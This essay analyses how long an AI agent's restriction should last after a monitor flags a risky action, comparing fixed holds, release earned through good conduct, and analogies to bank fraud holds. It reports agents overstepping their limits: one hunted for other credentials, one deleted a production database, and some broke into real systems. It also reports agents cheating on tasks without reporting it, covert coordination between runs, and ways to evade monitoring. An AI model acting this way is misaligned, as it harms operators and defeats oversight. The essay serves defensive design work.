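# How Long an AI Agent's Risky Action Should Restrict What It May Do Next

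## What a restriction is and how it can end

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. It works in a loop, reading the state of the task, picking an action, calling a tool and reading the result, sometimes for many hours. A run, which many products call a session, is one continuous execution of that loop with one working memory. An agent identity is the account or credential the agent acts under, and it can last longer than any single run.

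Permissions determine which actions the agent may take and which need approval first. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the manual setting requires the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead. By default it blocks many actions, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outside addresses. A monitor can be a model like this one, a fixed rule that checks each command against a list, or a person watching a screen.

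Blocking an action deals with that action only. The monitor can also record the action as suspicious. This record, called a flag, can put the agent into an elevated-risk state, a stored condition under which the agent has fewer permissions than usual. The restriction is this reduction in permissions, and it lasts until a release condition is met. Designers disagree about what that condition should be.

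### Judging one action or the whole run

A lasting restriction depends on a record of what happened earlier, and many access rules don't use one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, writes rules for agents in a language called Cedar. As InfoQ (2026) explains, Cedar always gives the same answer to the same request, whatever came before it. Auditors like that property, but it means no Cedar rule can deny a request because of something that happened ten minutes earlier.

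AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) lists failures that go uncaught as a result. One agent looks up a customer but sends money to an account number it invented. Another places dozens of trades in a loop, each within the rules, until their total far exceeds the risk limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds the example of an agent that leaks data by reading a confidential document and then sending an external message. Each action is allowed separately, but nobody meant to allow that sequence.

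The remedy is to judge each action together with the history of the run. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) writes this as a pair $(a, C)$, where $a$ is the proposed action and $C$ is the accumulated record of everything before it. Some designs boil the record down to one number. Chitan (2026), in *Session Risk Memory (SRM)*, updates a risk score after every action:

$$R_t = 0.75\,R_{t-1} + 0.25\,r_t$$

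Here $r_t$ is how far the latest action's risk exceeds the run's normal level, which the system estimates from the first three actions. The system flags the run once $R_t$ reaches 0.20.

Suppose the score is zero and the agent takes an action with $r_t = 1$, the worst possible value. The score rises to 0.25 and the run is flagged. After one harmless action, the score falls to 0.19, already below the threshold. This gradual fall is called decay. But under Chitan's rule, a run that has crossed the threshold stays flagged whatever happens next. A rule of this kind is called a latch. If Chitan had let the flag drop along with the score, the restriction would have ended after a single harmless action. So the formula for the score does not determine how long a restriction lasts, and that has to be chosen separately.

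### The choices behind an elevated-risk state

*Real-Time Risk Signals for AI Agent Authorization* (Gupta, 2026) gives a worked example that includes most parts of a restriction. An agent that reconciles a company's payments normally reads 15 invoices a minute, but it suddenly reads 847 in 12 seconds. The software running the agent reports the anomaly, and the agent's risk score rises from 0 to 45. Reading invoices requires a score below 30, so the agent's next attempt fails. The failed attempt adds 20 points, which pushes the score past the 60-point threshold for revoking the session. The agent is locked out about five seconds after the anomaly is detected and stays suspended "pending review".

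Gupta carefully describes how an agent enters an elevated-risk state but says almost nothing about how it leaves. The sample code only adds to the score, and Gupta doesn't explain what the review has to establish.

Events other than a risky action can also trigger a restriction. In Gupta's system, the score also rises if the employee who delegated the work loses a login credential. AWS describes a banking agent that loses the ability to trade after 15 minutes without contact from the human advisor. A trigger can also change each time it fires. *RATION* (2026) describes a risk-control system that blocks any call that breaks an explicit rule. When an agent only exceeds a behavioral threshold, the system holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises that threshold to 1.5 times its previous value. A limit of 20 would become 30, then 45. Each warning therefore lets the agent go further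 before the next one, which is sensible if most warnings are false alarms but worrying otherwise.

Restrictions also vary in severity. AWS's banking agent drops to read-only access and can still look up prices. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* provides for deferring an action or requiring stronger authorization when the agent has drifted far from the original request. A monitor that Anthropic built in August 2026 for its test environments is more severe. When a model tries to break out of the environment, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

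A restriction can apply to the run, the agent identity or the model itself. AWS's *Temporal policies* ties its history to one session and looks back at most 24 hours. The documentation warns that a new session begins a new count, so any restriction built on that history disappears when somebody starts a new run. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that would evade such a restriction. One session lists files, the next reads a configuration file, a third summarizes the credentials, and a fourth sends a "report" to an outside address. Gupta attaches the score to the agent identity instead, and sub-agents inherit their parent's risk. Anthropic applied a broader restriction after its models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, pausing all outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models.

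A wider restriction leaves fewer gaps but also affects runs that did nothing wrong. How wide it needs to be depends partly on what agents can pass to one another. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, recounts that during cybersecurity tests in the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents used a shared software store as a message board, where separate runs exchanged credentials and techniques. If one run had been stopped, the others could still have used everything it had posted.

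The same case shows how a poor release condition can lead to harm. On June 27, monitoring picked up port scanning, a way of probing a network for openings, and the evaluation carried on. After an outage, responders removed the compromised software and revoked credentials. Evaluations then resumed before OpenAI had connected the message board with the repeated probing. On July 9, agents took control of the machine that hosted a test sandbox, and over the following days they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In effect, the release condition was repairing the visible damage, and it did not require anyone to ask why the agents had been scanning. Raftari relies on the companies' own accounts and has the benefit of hindsight, and the signs were surely harder to read in June.

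Release can also be partial. After Anthropic paused the riskier training environments for its unreleased models, most training resumed within several weeks, but some environments stayed closed until a person could review them, and others until a better monitor was ready. In the AWS example, by contrast, the agent regains full access as soon as the advisor returns, although each trade above $25,000 still needs its own approval. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a design with no release during a run. The constraints can tighten each time the agent opens a data source, and they never relax before the run ends.

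### Why an agent does something dangerous

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

1. Overeagerness. The agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find.
2. Honest mistake. The agent misjudges what an action will affect. It takes a shared database for a test copy, say.
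3. Injected instructions. Someone has planted text in a file, web page or tool result, and that text redirects the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
4. Misalignment. The agent pursues a goal of its own.

When Anthropic published this list in March 2026, it said it did not currently see the fourth item in practice. By September it had changed its assessment. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and attributed them to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning about evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. The models were pursuing their assigned exercises throughout. The incidents are hard to place under either the first or the fourth item, because a reckless agent pursuing the user's goal and an overeager one can look the same to an observer.

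The cause of a risky action doesn't matter much when deciding whether to block it, and Anthropic says the monitor should stop the action whatever the cause. The cause matters a great deal when deciding whether to lift a restriction. An agent that mistook a shared database for a test copy may need only a correction. An injected instruction can stay in the run's working memory and steer the agent again an hour later, while a fresh run that never opens the poisoned file is unaffected. A misaligned model has the same tendency in every run. The monitor often lacks the information to tell these causes apart. Claude Code's monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to allow an action.

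A monitor's false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags or blocks, and its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Designers can usually lower one only by raising the other. In Anthropic's March tests, the full monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of overeager ones. Availability is how fully the agent can do its legitimate work when someone needs it done.

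The harm a false alarm does to availability depends on what the monitor does next. If it only blocks the action, the agent loses one attempt and tries another way. Claude Code normally works like this, with a counter of repeated blocks as a backstop. If the monitor also imposes a restriction, the agent loses everything it could have done before release. A risky action that the monitor misses raises no flag, so even a strict release condition does not apply to it.

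### The overnight job

The five answers are easiest to compare on a single case. A coding agent is working overnight on a job due at 06:00. At 22:00 it meets a login error and tries to search configuration files for other access tokens, the strings of characters that let a program into a service, instead of stopping or reporting the problem. The monitor blocks the search before it runs and flags the agent. Nobody will be at work to review the flag until 08:00, two hours after the deadline.

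The example is realistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions Nuro, a company whose research agents work overnight and return finished code for review by morning. The search for tokens comes from Anthropic's internal incident log, where an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for tokens it could use instead. Anthropic's monitor blocks this because the tokens could belong to a different task.

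On April 24, 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task, searched unrelated files and found a token with sweeping permissions. Nothing blocked the agent, and it deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* describes the deletion as a single call to the hosting provider. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the disruption lasted about 30 hours and that the company has since recovered its data. A monitor would have had no long run of suspicious behavior to detect between the search and the deletion.

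Any of the four causes could explain what happened at 22:00. The agent may have been overeager to finish, or it may have believed that the other tokens belonged to the project. A file it read earlier may have contained an instruction to collect credentials, or the model may have had some purpose of its own. The flag looks the same in each case and the login error is still there, which leaves open when the restriction should end.

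1. After a fixed time: a one-hour hold would end at 23:00, whatever the agent had done in the meantime.
2. After enough good conduct: the agent would regain its permissions step by step as it completed harmless actions, using whatever tools the restriction had left it.
3. After a fresh authorization: the restriction would end when someone entitled to do so granted permission again, which could take two minutes if the job's owner answered the phone, or ten hours.
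4. After a human investigation: a person would first have to find out why the agent went looking for tokens, so with nobody in before 08:00 the restricted work would miss its deadline.
5. Never within the same run: the restriction would last as long as the run did, and only a new run could start with normal permissions.

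## The case for a fixed waiting period

A fixed hold has practical advantages that are hard to get otherwise, though it may sound careless. After a one-hour hold, for example, the overnight agent gets its permissions back even if nobody has looked at the flag.

With a fixed waiting period, everyone knows from the start when the restriction will end. At 22:00, the job's owner can work out that once it ends, seven hours will remain before the deadline. Similarly, the federal rule in eCFR's *§ 229.13 Exceptions* usually requires a US bank that delays access to money from a deposited check to send the customer a written notice with the reason and the release date.

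A fixed hold also needs no reviewer, so nobody has to be awake at 23:00 to decide when it ends. This also prevents the agent from talking its way out early, as it might if a tired employee or another model made the decision.

Perhaps most importantly, a fixed hold ends even if everyone forgets about it. Gupta's payments agent is suspended "pending review", so if the review never happens, the suspension never ends. Finance has a similar problem. US brokerage firms that suspect fraud against an older customer can report it to the authorities and hold the money in the meantime. Firms have complained that some authorities don't even answer requests for an update, according to *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) from FINRA, the not-for-profit body that regulates the firms. If the hold lasted until the authority replied, a customer's savings could stay frozen for years.

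None of this determines how long the clock should run.

### What a wait is for

The usual reason to wait is that evidence will arrive in the meantime. Let $p$ be the probability, at the start of the hold, that the flagged action was part of something harmful. If it was, let $F$ be the probability that a warning reaches somebody before the hold ends. Assume for simplicity that a harmless action never produces a warning. If the hold passes quietly, the probability of harm becomes

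$$p' = \frac{p(1-F)}{p(1-F) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 20%. If a harmful action would trigger a warning during the hold nine times out of ten, a hold that ends without one lowers the probability of harm to about 2.4%. If no warning could arrive, $F$ is zero and the probability stays at 20%, however long the hold lasts. A 24-hour hold is therefore better than a one-hour hold if the evidence usually takes most of a day to arrive. If it takes ten minutes or three months, the extra 23 hours mostly add delay.

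Fraud rules are a good test of this principle because their writers had to choose a number of days and often explained why.

### Evidence that arrives by itself

When a customer deposits a check, the bank doesn't yet know whether the check is good. It will find out by waiting, because the other bank will either pay the check or return it. Regulation CC, the US rule on deposits, limits how long the customer must wait for the money. According to the official commentary, reproduced on BankersOnline, many bad checks won't have been returned by then.

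The rule therefore allows a longer hold when the risk is higher, such as when deposits exceed $6,725 in one day, a check has already bounced once, or specific facts give the bank reasonable cause to doubt that the check will clear. The extra time is normally at most one, five or six business days, depending on the kind of check. The bank can extend it further without asking anyone, but it then has the burden of showing that the longer period was reasonable.

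A customer whose good check is held may overdraw the account while waiting. The rule makes the bank bear part of the cost of such a mistaken hold. If the bank doubted the check and gave no written notice when the customer deposited it, the bank must waive the overdraft fees that the delay caused or refund them on request.

One trigger, repeated overdrafts, doesn't fit the pattern. The bank can apply longer holds until six months after the customer's last overdraft, and each new overdraft restarts the six months. The bank treats the customer as a higher risk because of past conduct, not because it is waiting to hear about a particular check.

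### Evidence that somebody has to collect

A suspicious bank transfer triggers no automatic response, so somebody has to phone the customer. UK banks must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. Since October 30, 2024, they have been able to take up to 72 hours more, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. To use the extra time, a bank must have reasonable grounds, by the end of that next business day, to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.

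Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) notes that the bank can use the extra time only to make enquiries with the customer or a relevant third party, and that the delay can't be longer than necessary. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* quotes the minister responsible, who hoped that a conversation would "break the fraudster's spell". If the customer answers on the first afternoon and the payment is genuine, the bank has no reason to keep waiting.

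The UK delay also ends differently from an agent's fixed hold. The bank must decide by the end of the delay whether to make the payment, and the Treasury document hosted by Addleshaw Goddard explains that it can still refuse if it gives its reasons. The agent's permissions would come back automatically at 23:00.

Some evidence takes months to collect. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets a brokerage firm hold a withdrawal or trade for up to 15 business days if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or an adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect themselves. The firm must start an internal review immediately. It can add 10 business days if the review supports its suspicion, then another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state regulator, an agency or a court. The hold ends after 55 business days unless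 one of those authorities extends it, and they can also end it early.

FINRA thinks that most matters finish within 55 business days, the maximum hold since 2022. In a 2020 survey, when the maximum was 25 business days, about 53% of the firms that responded had been unable to resolve a matter in that time. FINRA estimates from the same survey that about 28% of firms face matters that take more than 50 days. These percentages don't measure how often a hold expires too early, because a firm with one slow case in a hundred counts the same as a firm where every case is slow.

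The limit also roughly matches the average length of an investigation by adult protective services, the agencies that look into abuse of vulnerable adults, according to a letter from their national association that FINRA cites. But the average is a poor basis for setting the length of a hold, because many investigations take longer. It also includes cases of physical abuse and neglect. Financial cases are often the slowest, and some stay open for more than a year.

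In August 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the federal markets regulator to allow three more extensions of 30 business days each. This would raise the maximum to 145 business days, or 29 weeks. A firm could use each extension only if it had asked the authority for an update, received no answer and still believed that the customer was being exploited. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, had already objected to "months-long freezes" for customers who have done nothing wrong, as InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports. FINRA accepts that longer holds can make customers miss investment opportunities and can disrupt urgent payments, but says it can't estimate how much harm this would do. Its guidance already requires firms that restrict a whole account to allow legitimate payments, such as regular bills.

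The same filing would create a shorter delay for customers of any age. In January, FINRA suggested five business days. It later raised this to 10 after firms and advocacy groups asked for more time. Ten days would give a firm a better chance of reaching the customer and perhaps meeting in person.

A hold on a 40-year-old's money could last at most 10 days, while a hold on a 70-year-old's could last 145. FINRA's explanation for the difference, given in January, fits the principle well. Public agencies investigate the exploitation of older people, and they need time to do it. There may be no such agency for younger customers, so a longer hold would be less useful. FINRA also says that older victims have less chance of recovering from a large loss.

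Congress has used a similar structure for mutual funds. A bill that passed the Senate on November 18, 2026 would let funds hold a suspicious withdrawal for 15 business days, plus 10 more once the exploitation is confirmed. A court or state regulator could approve a longer freeze. The bill was awaiting the president's signature when Almazora (2026) described it in *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*.

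### Waiting for a change of mind

Some scam victims in Singapore are so convinced that the scammer is genuine that they keep sending money after the police have warned them, and it is hard to predict when they will change their minds. Since July 2025, a police officer who reasonably believes that someone will send money to a scammer can order banks to block that person's transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit, but only after the police have exhausted other ways of convincing the person.

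An order lasts up to 30 days. The police can extend it five times, by up to 30 days each time, for a total of up to about six months, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). They can cancel it early if they decide the person is no longer at risk. Meanwhile, they gather evidence that might persuade the victim and ask relatives to help. The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

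By February 15, 2026, the police had issued 12 orders, and three had ended. One ended because the person was no longer at risk, and the other two reached the legal maximum, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). The police presumably still saw a risk in those two cases, since they had used every extension. Three cases are far too few to calculate a success rate. The ministry had expected 10 or more orders a month, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Police can control bank accounts of scam victims in S'pore*, so the police may be reserving the power for the most stubborn cases.

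The first order went to a 75-year-old woman who had sent about S$600,000 to someone posing as Elon Musk. The police issued it on July 10, 2025, so even with every extension it would have run out in early January 2026. In late March, her daughters said she still didn't believe it was a scam, according to Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk, transferred S$600,000* (2026). They also said she had been diagnosed with psychosis, so the case may be unusual. The order helped by blocking transfers, and one daughter called it the best thing that had ever happened to the family, but the months of waiting didn't change her mother's mind.

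The orders also burden the people they protect. Ten of the first 12 recipients had to ask the police for money for daily expenses, and the police approved those requests. A member of parliament asked about softer restrictions, such as transaction limits. The banks said these would require significant changes to their systems, and the ministry decided not to prioritize them.

The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) would give police new powers against scammers. They could disable a suspicious account for 30 days and extend that once. They could also restrict a person's access to a service for up to three years if they suspected that person of using it for scams. Disabling one account does little to stop a person who can open another. The choice between these powers resembles the choice between restricting one run of an agent and restricting its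 identity.

### Security delays and lockouts

Apple uses a much shorter hold for phone theft, where the evidence usually arrives quickly because most people notice fairly soon that their phone is gone. When an iPhone is away from familiar places such as home or work, its Stolen Device Protection feature requires a face or fingerprint scan, a one-hour wait and a second scan before anyone can change the password of the owner's Apple account. During the wait, which Apple calls a Security Delay, the owner can mark the phone as lost from another device. The wait alone doesn't lift the restriction, since the second scan is still required.

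Agents could have a similar delay before irreversible actions. If PocketOS's hosting provider had alerted the company and waited an hour before deleting anything, somebody might have saved the database.

Account lockouts work for a different reason. Suppose a website blocks logins for 15 minutes after five wrong passwords. The block slows down an attacker who needs many guesses, even if nobody learns anything during the wait. The attacker gets 480 guesses a day, so trying every six-digit code would take more than five years.

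So a timed hold can be useful even when no evidence will arrive, if the danger depends on repeated attempts. An agent that scans a network for openings makes many attempts, and regular pauses would slow it down a lot. They would do very little to reduce the harm from an action that causes all its damage at once, such as the single call that deleted PocketOS's data.

A well-known weakness of lockouts is that anyone who knows a username can shut out the owner by entering wrong passwords on purpose, for instance during the last minutes of an online auction. An attacker who repeats this every 15 minutes can keep the owner out all day. Microsoft's login service reduces the problem by counting failures from familiar and unfamiliar locations separately, so a stranger's failed attempts needn't lock out the owner. Other services slow down the source of the attempts instead of locking the account,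 or let the owner unlock it with a second proof of identity.

An outsider could do the same thing to an agent by planting text in a web page or file that provokes an action the monitor will flag. The action doesn't need to succeed, because the hold stops the agent's work. This could be serious if the agent's job is to respond to security incidents. If the hold covers the whole agent identity, a single planted page could stop every run under that identity.

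The closest equivalent to Microsoft's remedy is to trace the suspicious action to its source. If a web page caused it, the operator can block the page and restart the agent from a point before it read the page. A fixed waiting period can't do this, because someone or something has to identify the page first.

### What an idle agent reveals

Waiting can help people avoid scams, partly because a few days away from the scammer may let strong emotions fade. FINRA cites an experiment in which strong emotions, whether pleasant or unpleasant, made people more inclined to buy falsely advertised items.

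A paused agent doesn't change in this way. At 23:00 it has the same underlying model and the same text in its working memory as at 22:00, so any planted instruction or mistaken belief is still there.

The agent's good behavior during the hour is also weak evidence, because a fully paused agent has no opportunity to misbehave. In the formula above, its inactivity adds nothing to $F$. An agent that keeps working under a partial restriction leaves a record, and scores that fall with each clean action rely on that record.

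The evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere. The job's owner might see an alert. An automated scan might find a planted instruction in a file the agent opened. A second run might read the same file and start looking for tokens too, which would suggest that the file was the problem. The situation can also become safer over time without any new evidence. The login service might recover from an outage, or the exposed tokens might expire.

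A scan takes minutes, so a hold that waits for one can be short, but noticing a pattern across many runs can take weeks. In the OpenAI case, 12 days passed between the port scanning and the takeover of the sandbox's host machine, so a 24-hour hold would have expired 11 days before the takeover. A two-week hold would have lasted past that date, but extra time raises $F$ only if someone uses it to investigate. Nobody had connected the evidence that was already there, so the longer hold might only have postponed the takeover.

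### One hour or 24 hours for the overnight job

The one-hour hold ends at 23:00 and leaves seven hours for the job. It is sensible if a scan of the agent's files will finish by then, or if the login error comes from a short outage. Otherwise the agent resumes with the same working memory, gets the same error and may well try the same search again.

Suppose the agent tries again after each hold, and each blocked search brings another one-hour hold. It could try at 23:00 and every hour until 05:00, seven times in all. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the miss rate for overeager actions in Anthropic's March tests, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.83^7$, or about 73%. The real chance is probably lower, because a monitor that has blocked a search once is likely to block an identical one. But the agent could vary its search, and a simple one-hour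 hold doesn't get longer with repeated attempts. Even if the monitor blocked every attempt, the agent would spend the whole night on hold.

A 24-hour hold ends at 22:00 the next evening, 16 hours after the deadline. Staff arrive at 08:00, so they have time to review the flag. If they clear the agent at 08:30, the remaining 13.5 hours are wasted unless someone can end the hold early, as Singapore's police can. If nobody does the review, the company misses its deadline and the agent still gets its permissions back.

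A hold of about 11 hours would fit the evidence better, because it would last until someone had been at work for an hour. But any hold that waits for the evidence will miss the deadline, because the evidence depends on a person who arrives two hours after the job is due.

The company could narrow the hold, though, by blocking the agent's access to credentials and outside services while letting it edit and test code, much as a brokerage firm keeps paying a customer's bills during a fraud hold. Whether the agent finishes the job by 06:00 would then depend on how much of it the agent can do without that access.

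## The case for earning permissions back through good conduct

A restriction can also end once the agent has behaved well for long enough. The overnight agent would keep editing and testing code after 22:00, and the monitor would keep checking each action. Every harmless action would count toward lifting the restriction, and another flag would reset the count to zero.

Like a fixed hold, this rule works without anyone awake at 23:00, but the length of the restriction depends on what the agent does. The agent gets its permissions back fairly soon if its search for tokens was a one-off mistake, but not at all if it keeps searching. It also keeps working in the meantime, which provides evidence about its conduct that a paused agent can't provide.

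The hard part is deciding how much good conduct is enough. Reasonable-looking assumptions give answers anywhere from five clean trials to three thousand.

### Counting actions instead of hours

A time-based restriction ends on schedule whatever the agent does. An agent that spends 50 minutes waiting for a slow test to finish gets through most of a one-hour hold without providing any evidence of how it behaves. If the restriction were measured in actions instead, the agent would still have nearly all of it left to work off. In a busy hour the same agent might take a hundred actions, and none of them would change when a time-based hold ends.

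Counting actions creates a different problem, because agents are fast and most actions are trivial. At its normal pace, Gupta's payments agent would complete 20 clean actions in 80 seconds, even if it wasn't trying to game the rule. Most steps in an ordinary task, such as listing a folder or running a test, look the same whether the agent is safe or dangerous. A clean action is informative only if a dangerous agent might well have acted differently at that point and the monitor would have detected it.

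The overnight agent's conduct is most informative when it runs into a login error or a similar obstacle. Reporting one such error and leaving it alone is better evidence about the 22:00 search than fifty tidy edits.

### How quickly a risk score falls

The decaying risk score in Chitan's Session Risk Memory looks ready-made for this purpose. Each harmless action cuts the score by a quarter, so a score that starts at $R_0$ falls to

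$$R_n = R_0 \times 0.75^n$$

after $n$ actions. The score halves when $0.75^n = 0.5$, which takes about 2.4 actions.

After one action of the worst possible risk, a single clean action brings the score back below the threshold of 0.20. An agent that took one extremely risky action after another could approach the maximum score of 1, but six clean actions would then bring it down to 0.18. The payments agent usually takes six actions in 24 seconds.

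That is far too fast for release, and because Chitan latches the flag, the falling score never releases anything. The decay helps with detection by keeping small blips from adding up to a false alarm over a long session.

A score that rises quickly and falls slowly needs separate weights for the rise and the fall, because slowing the decay with a single weight also slows the rise. For a score of 0.25 to take 300 clean actions to reach 0.20, the weight on the old score would have to increase from 0.75 to about 0.9993. Since the weights on the old score and the latest action add up to 1, the latest action would then count for only 0.07% of the score. Even the worst possible action would barely move it, and the agent would never enter the elevated-risk state.

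The score compares each action with a baseline set by the agent's first three actions. This keeps a security analyst's agent, whose normal work looks alarming, from constantly triggering the alarm, but it also gives a lenient baseline to a run that starts badly. An agent whose actions all sit 0.19 above the baseline also never reaches the threshold, because the score settles at 0.19. Chitan relies on a separate check of each action to catch attacks that begin at once. If the score were used to decide when to lift restrictions, a low score would only mean that the agent is behaving about as well as it did at the start.

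Chitan tested the system on 80 invented sessions, half of them harmless and half attacks. The attacks included gradual data theft, agents slowly collecting extra privileges, and agents that began to skip required approvals. The per-action check on its own caught all 40 attacks and also flagged 5% of the harmless sessions. Chitan reports that with the risk score added, the system still caught all 40 attacks and raised no false alarms.

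This improvement is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the combined system, which is supposed to block a session if either the per-action check or the score gives a reason to. Adding a second reason to block can't remove a false alarm that the first one already raised. The figures make more sense as results for the score alone, which also took slightly longer to catch attacks, averaging 4.45 actions instead of 4.05.

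Either way, the test doesn't cover release. The sessions were six or seven actions long and the first three set the baseline, which left at most four. Chitan labeled each whole session as harmless or an attack, so the test had no category for an agent that took one risky action and then behaved well. Testing a release rule would require sessions in which the agent recovers and others in which it only seems to, and measuring the harm that follows release in each.

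### How much clean conduct is enough

Suppose an agent breaks the rules in a fixed share $p$ of trials, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, the operator needs enough clean trials that an agent with a 1% rate would get through them less than 5% of the time:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

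So it takes 299 clean trials. Twenty clean trials would rule out only violation rates above about 14%. If the agent breaks the rules once along the way, the total rises to 473.

Even 1% may be too high. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a night would break the rules five times. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

If every flag resets the count, the monitor's false alarms make a long count harder to finish and keep some safe agents restricted for longer. In Anthropic's March tests, the monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a perfectly safe agent would have only a 30% chance of completing 299 actions without a reset, and would need about 580 actions on average to finish the count.

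These numbers are large partly because the calculation assumes no prior knowledge about the agent. An operator usually knows something about how safe and unsafe agents behave and wants to know which kind this one is, which is sometimes an easier question to answer.

The AI safety company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

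OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An operator knows which model it is running, so these rates are more useful as stand-ins for differences it doesn't know about, such as whether a normally reliable agent has picked up a planted instruction.

Let $g$ be the good agent's cheating rate and $b$ the bad agent's. One cheat multiplies the odds that the agent is bad by $b/g$. Each clean run multiplies the odds that it is good by $(1-g)/(1-b)$. The clean runs cancel the cheat once

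$$\left(\frac{1-g}{1-b}\right)^n \ge \frac{b}{g}$$

With $g = 0.8\%$ and $b = 62.8\%$, the cheat counts against the agent by a factor of $0.628/0.008 = 78.5$, and each clean run counts in its favor by a factor of $0.992/0.372 \approx 2.67$. Four clean runs give a combined factor of about 51 and five give about 135, so five are needed to offset the cheat. With $b = 4.1\%$, the factors are about 5.1 and 1.034, and 49 clean runs are needed.

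| Bad agent's cheating rate | One cheat favors "bad" by | One clean run favors "good" by | Clean runs to cancel one cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.8% | 78.5 | 2.67 | 5 |
| 7.8% | 9.8 | 1.076 | 32 |
| 4.1% | 5.1 | 1.034 | 49 |
| 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.004 | 101 |

The more often the bad agent cheats, the fewer clean runs it takes to rule it out. An agent that cheats most of the time would almost certainly have cheated again within five runs. One that cheats in 4.1% of runs behaves well nearly all the time, as the good agent does, so each clean run does little to distinguish them.

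The 1.2% and 7.8% rows show how uncertain these answers are. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. So even if an operator measured the bad agent's rate as carefully as Gray Swan did, the right number of clean runs could be anywhere from 32 to 101.

Canceling a cheat only returns the operator to their earlier level of suspicion. Suppose the operator initially thought there was a 10% chance that the agent was bad. With the 62.8% rate, one cheat raises this to about 90%, and five clean runs lower it to about 6%. With the 4.1% rate, one cheat raises it to 36%, and 49 clean runs lower it to just under 10%. Lowering it to 1% takes 7 clean runs after the cheat with the higher rate and 120 with the lower one.

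A clean result is weaker evidence of good conduct when the monitor misses some cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If the monitor missed 17% of cheats, as Anthropic's did with overeager actions, the 5 runs would become 6 and the 49 would become 59.

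The formula's assumption most likely to fail is independence, meaning that nothing in one run affects the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 70% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat on an earlier problem cheated on a new one, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Failures can therefore be correlated across runs that share a record.

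Several runs can also all go well for reasons unrelated to the agent's character. If an instruction planted in one file caused the agent to search for tokens, 49 clean runs in which it never opens that file are no evidence that it would resist the instruction. An agent may also behave better when it knows that someone is counting its clean runs.

### What probation and criminal records can teach

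Courts have long given people more freedom in return for good conduct. A person on probation lives in the community under supervision, usually for a set term. Baber and Johnson (2013) explain in *Early Termination of Supervision* that a US federal judge can end probation early if the person's conduct and the interest of justice warrant it, at any time for a minor offense and after one year for a felony.

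Good conduct makes release from probation possible but not automatic. Some judges have refused to end probation for people who merely obeyed its terms, since everyone on probation has to do that. An agent that earns its permissions back through a count of compliant actions faces an easier test, because it only has to obey.

The federal judiciary adopted policies in 2003 and 2005 to encourage early termination of supervision, partly to reduce officers' workload, according to U.S. Courts. Baber and Johnson concluded that this didn't compromise community safety. They checked 15,266 cases that closed in fiscal year 2008, including 3,814 that ended early, for new crimes over the next three years. The result is encouraging, but judges chose whom to release early, and presumably chose people who looked safe. Ending supervision automatically after a year of good conduct might not produce the same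 results.

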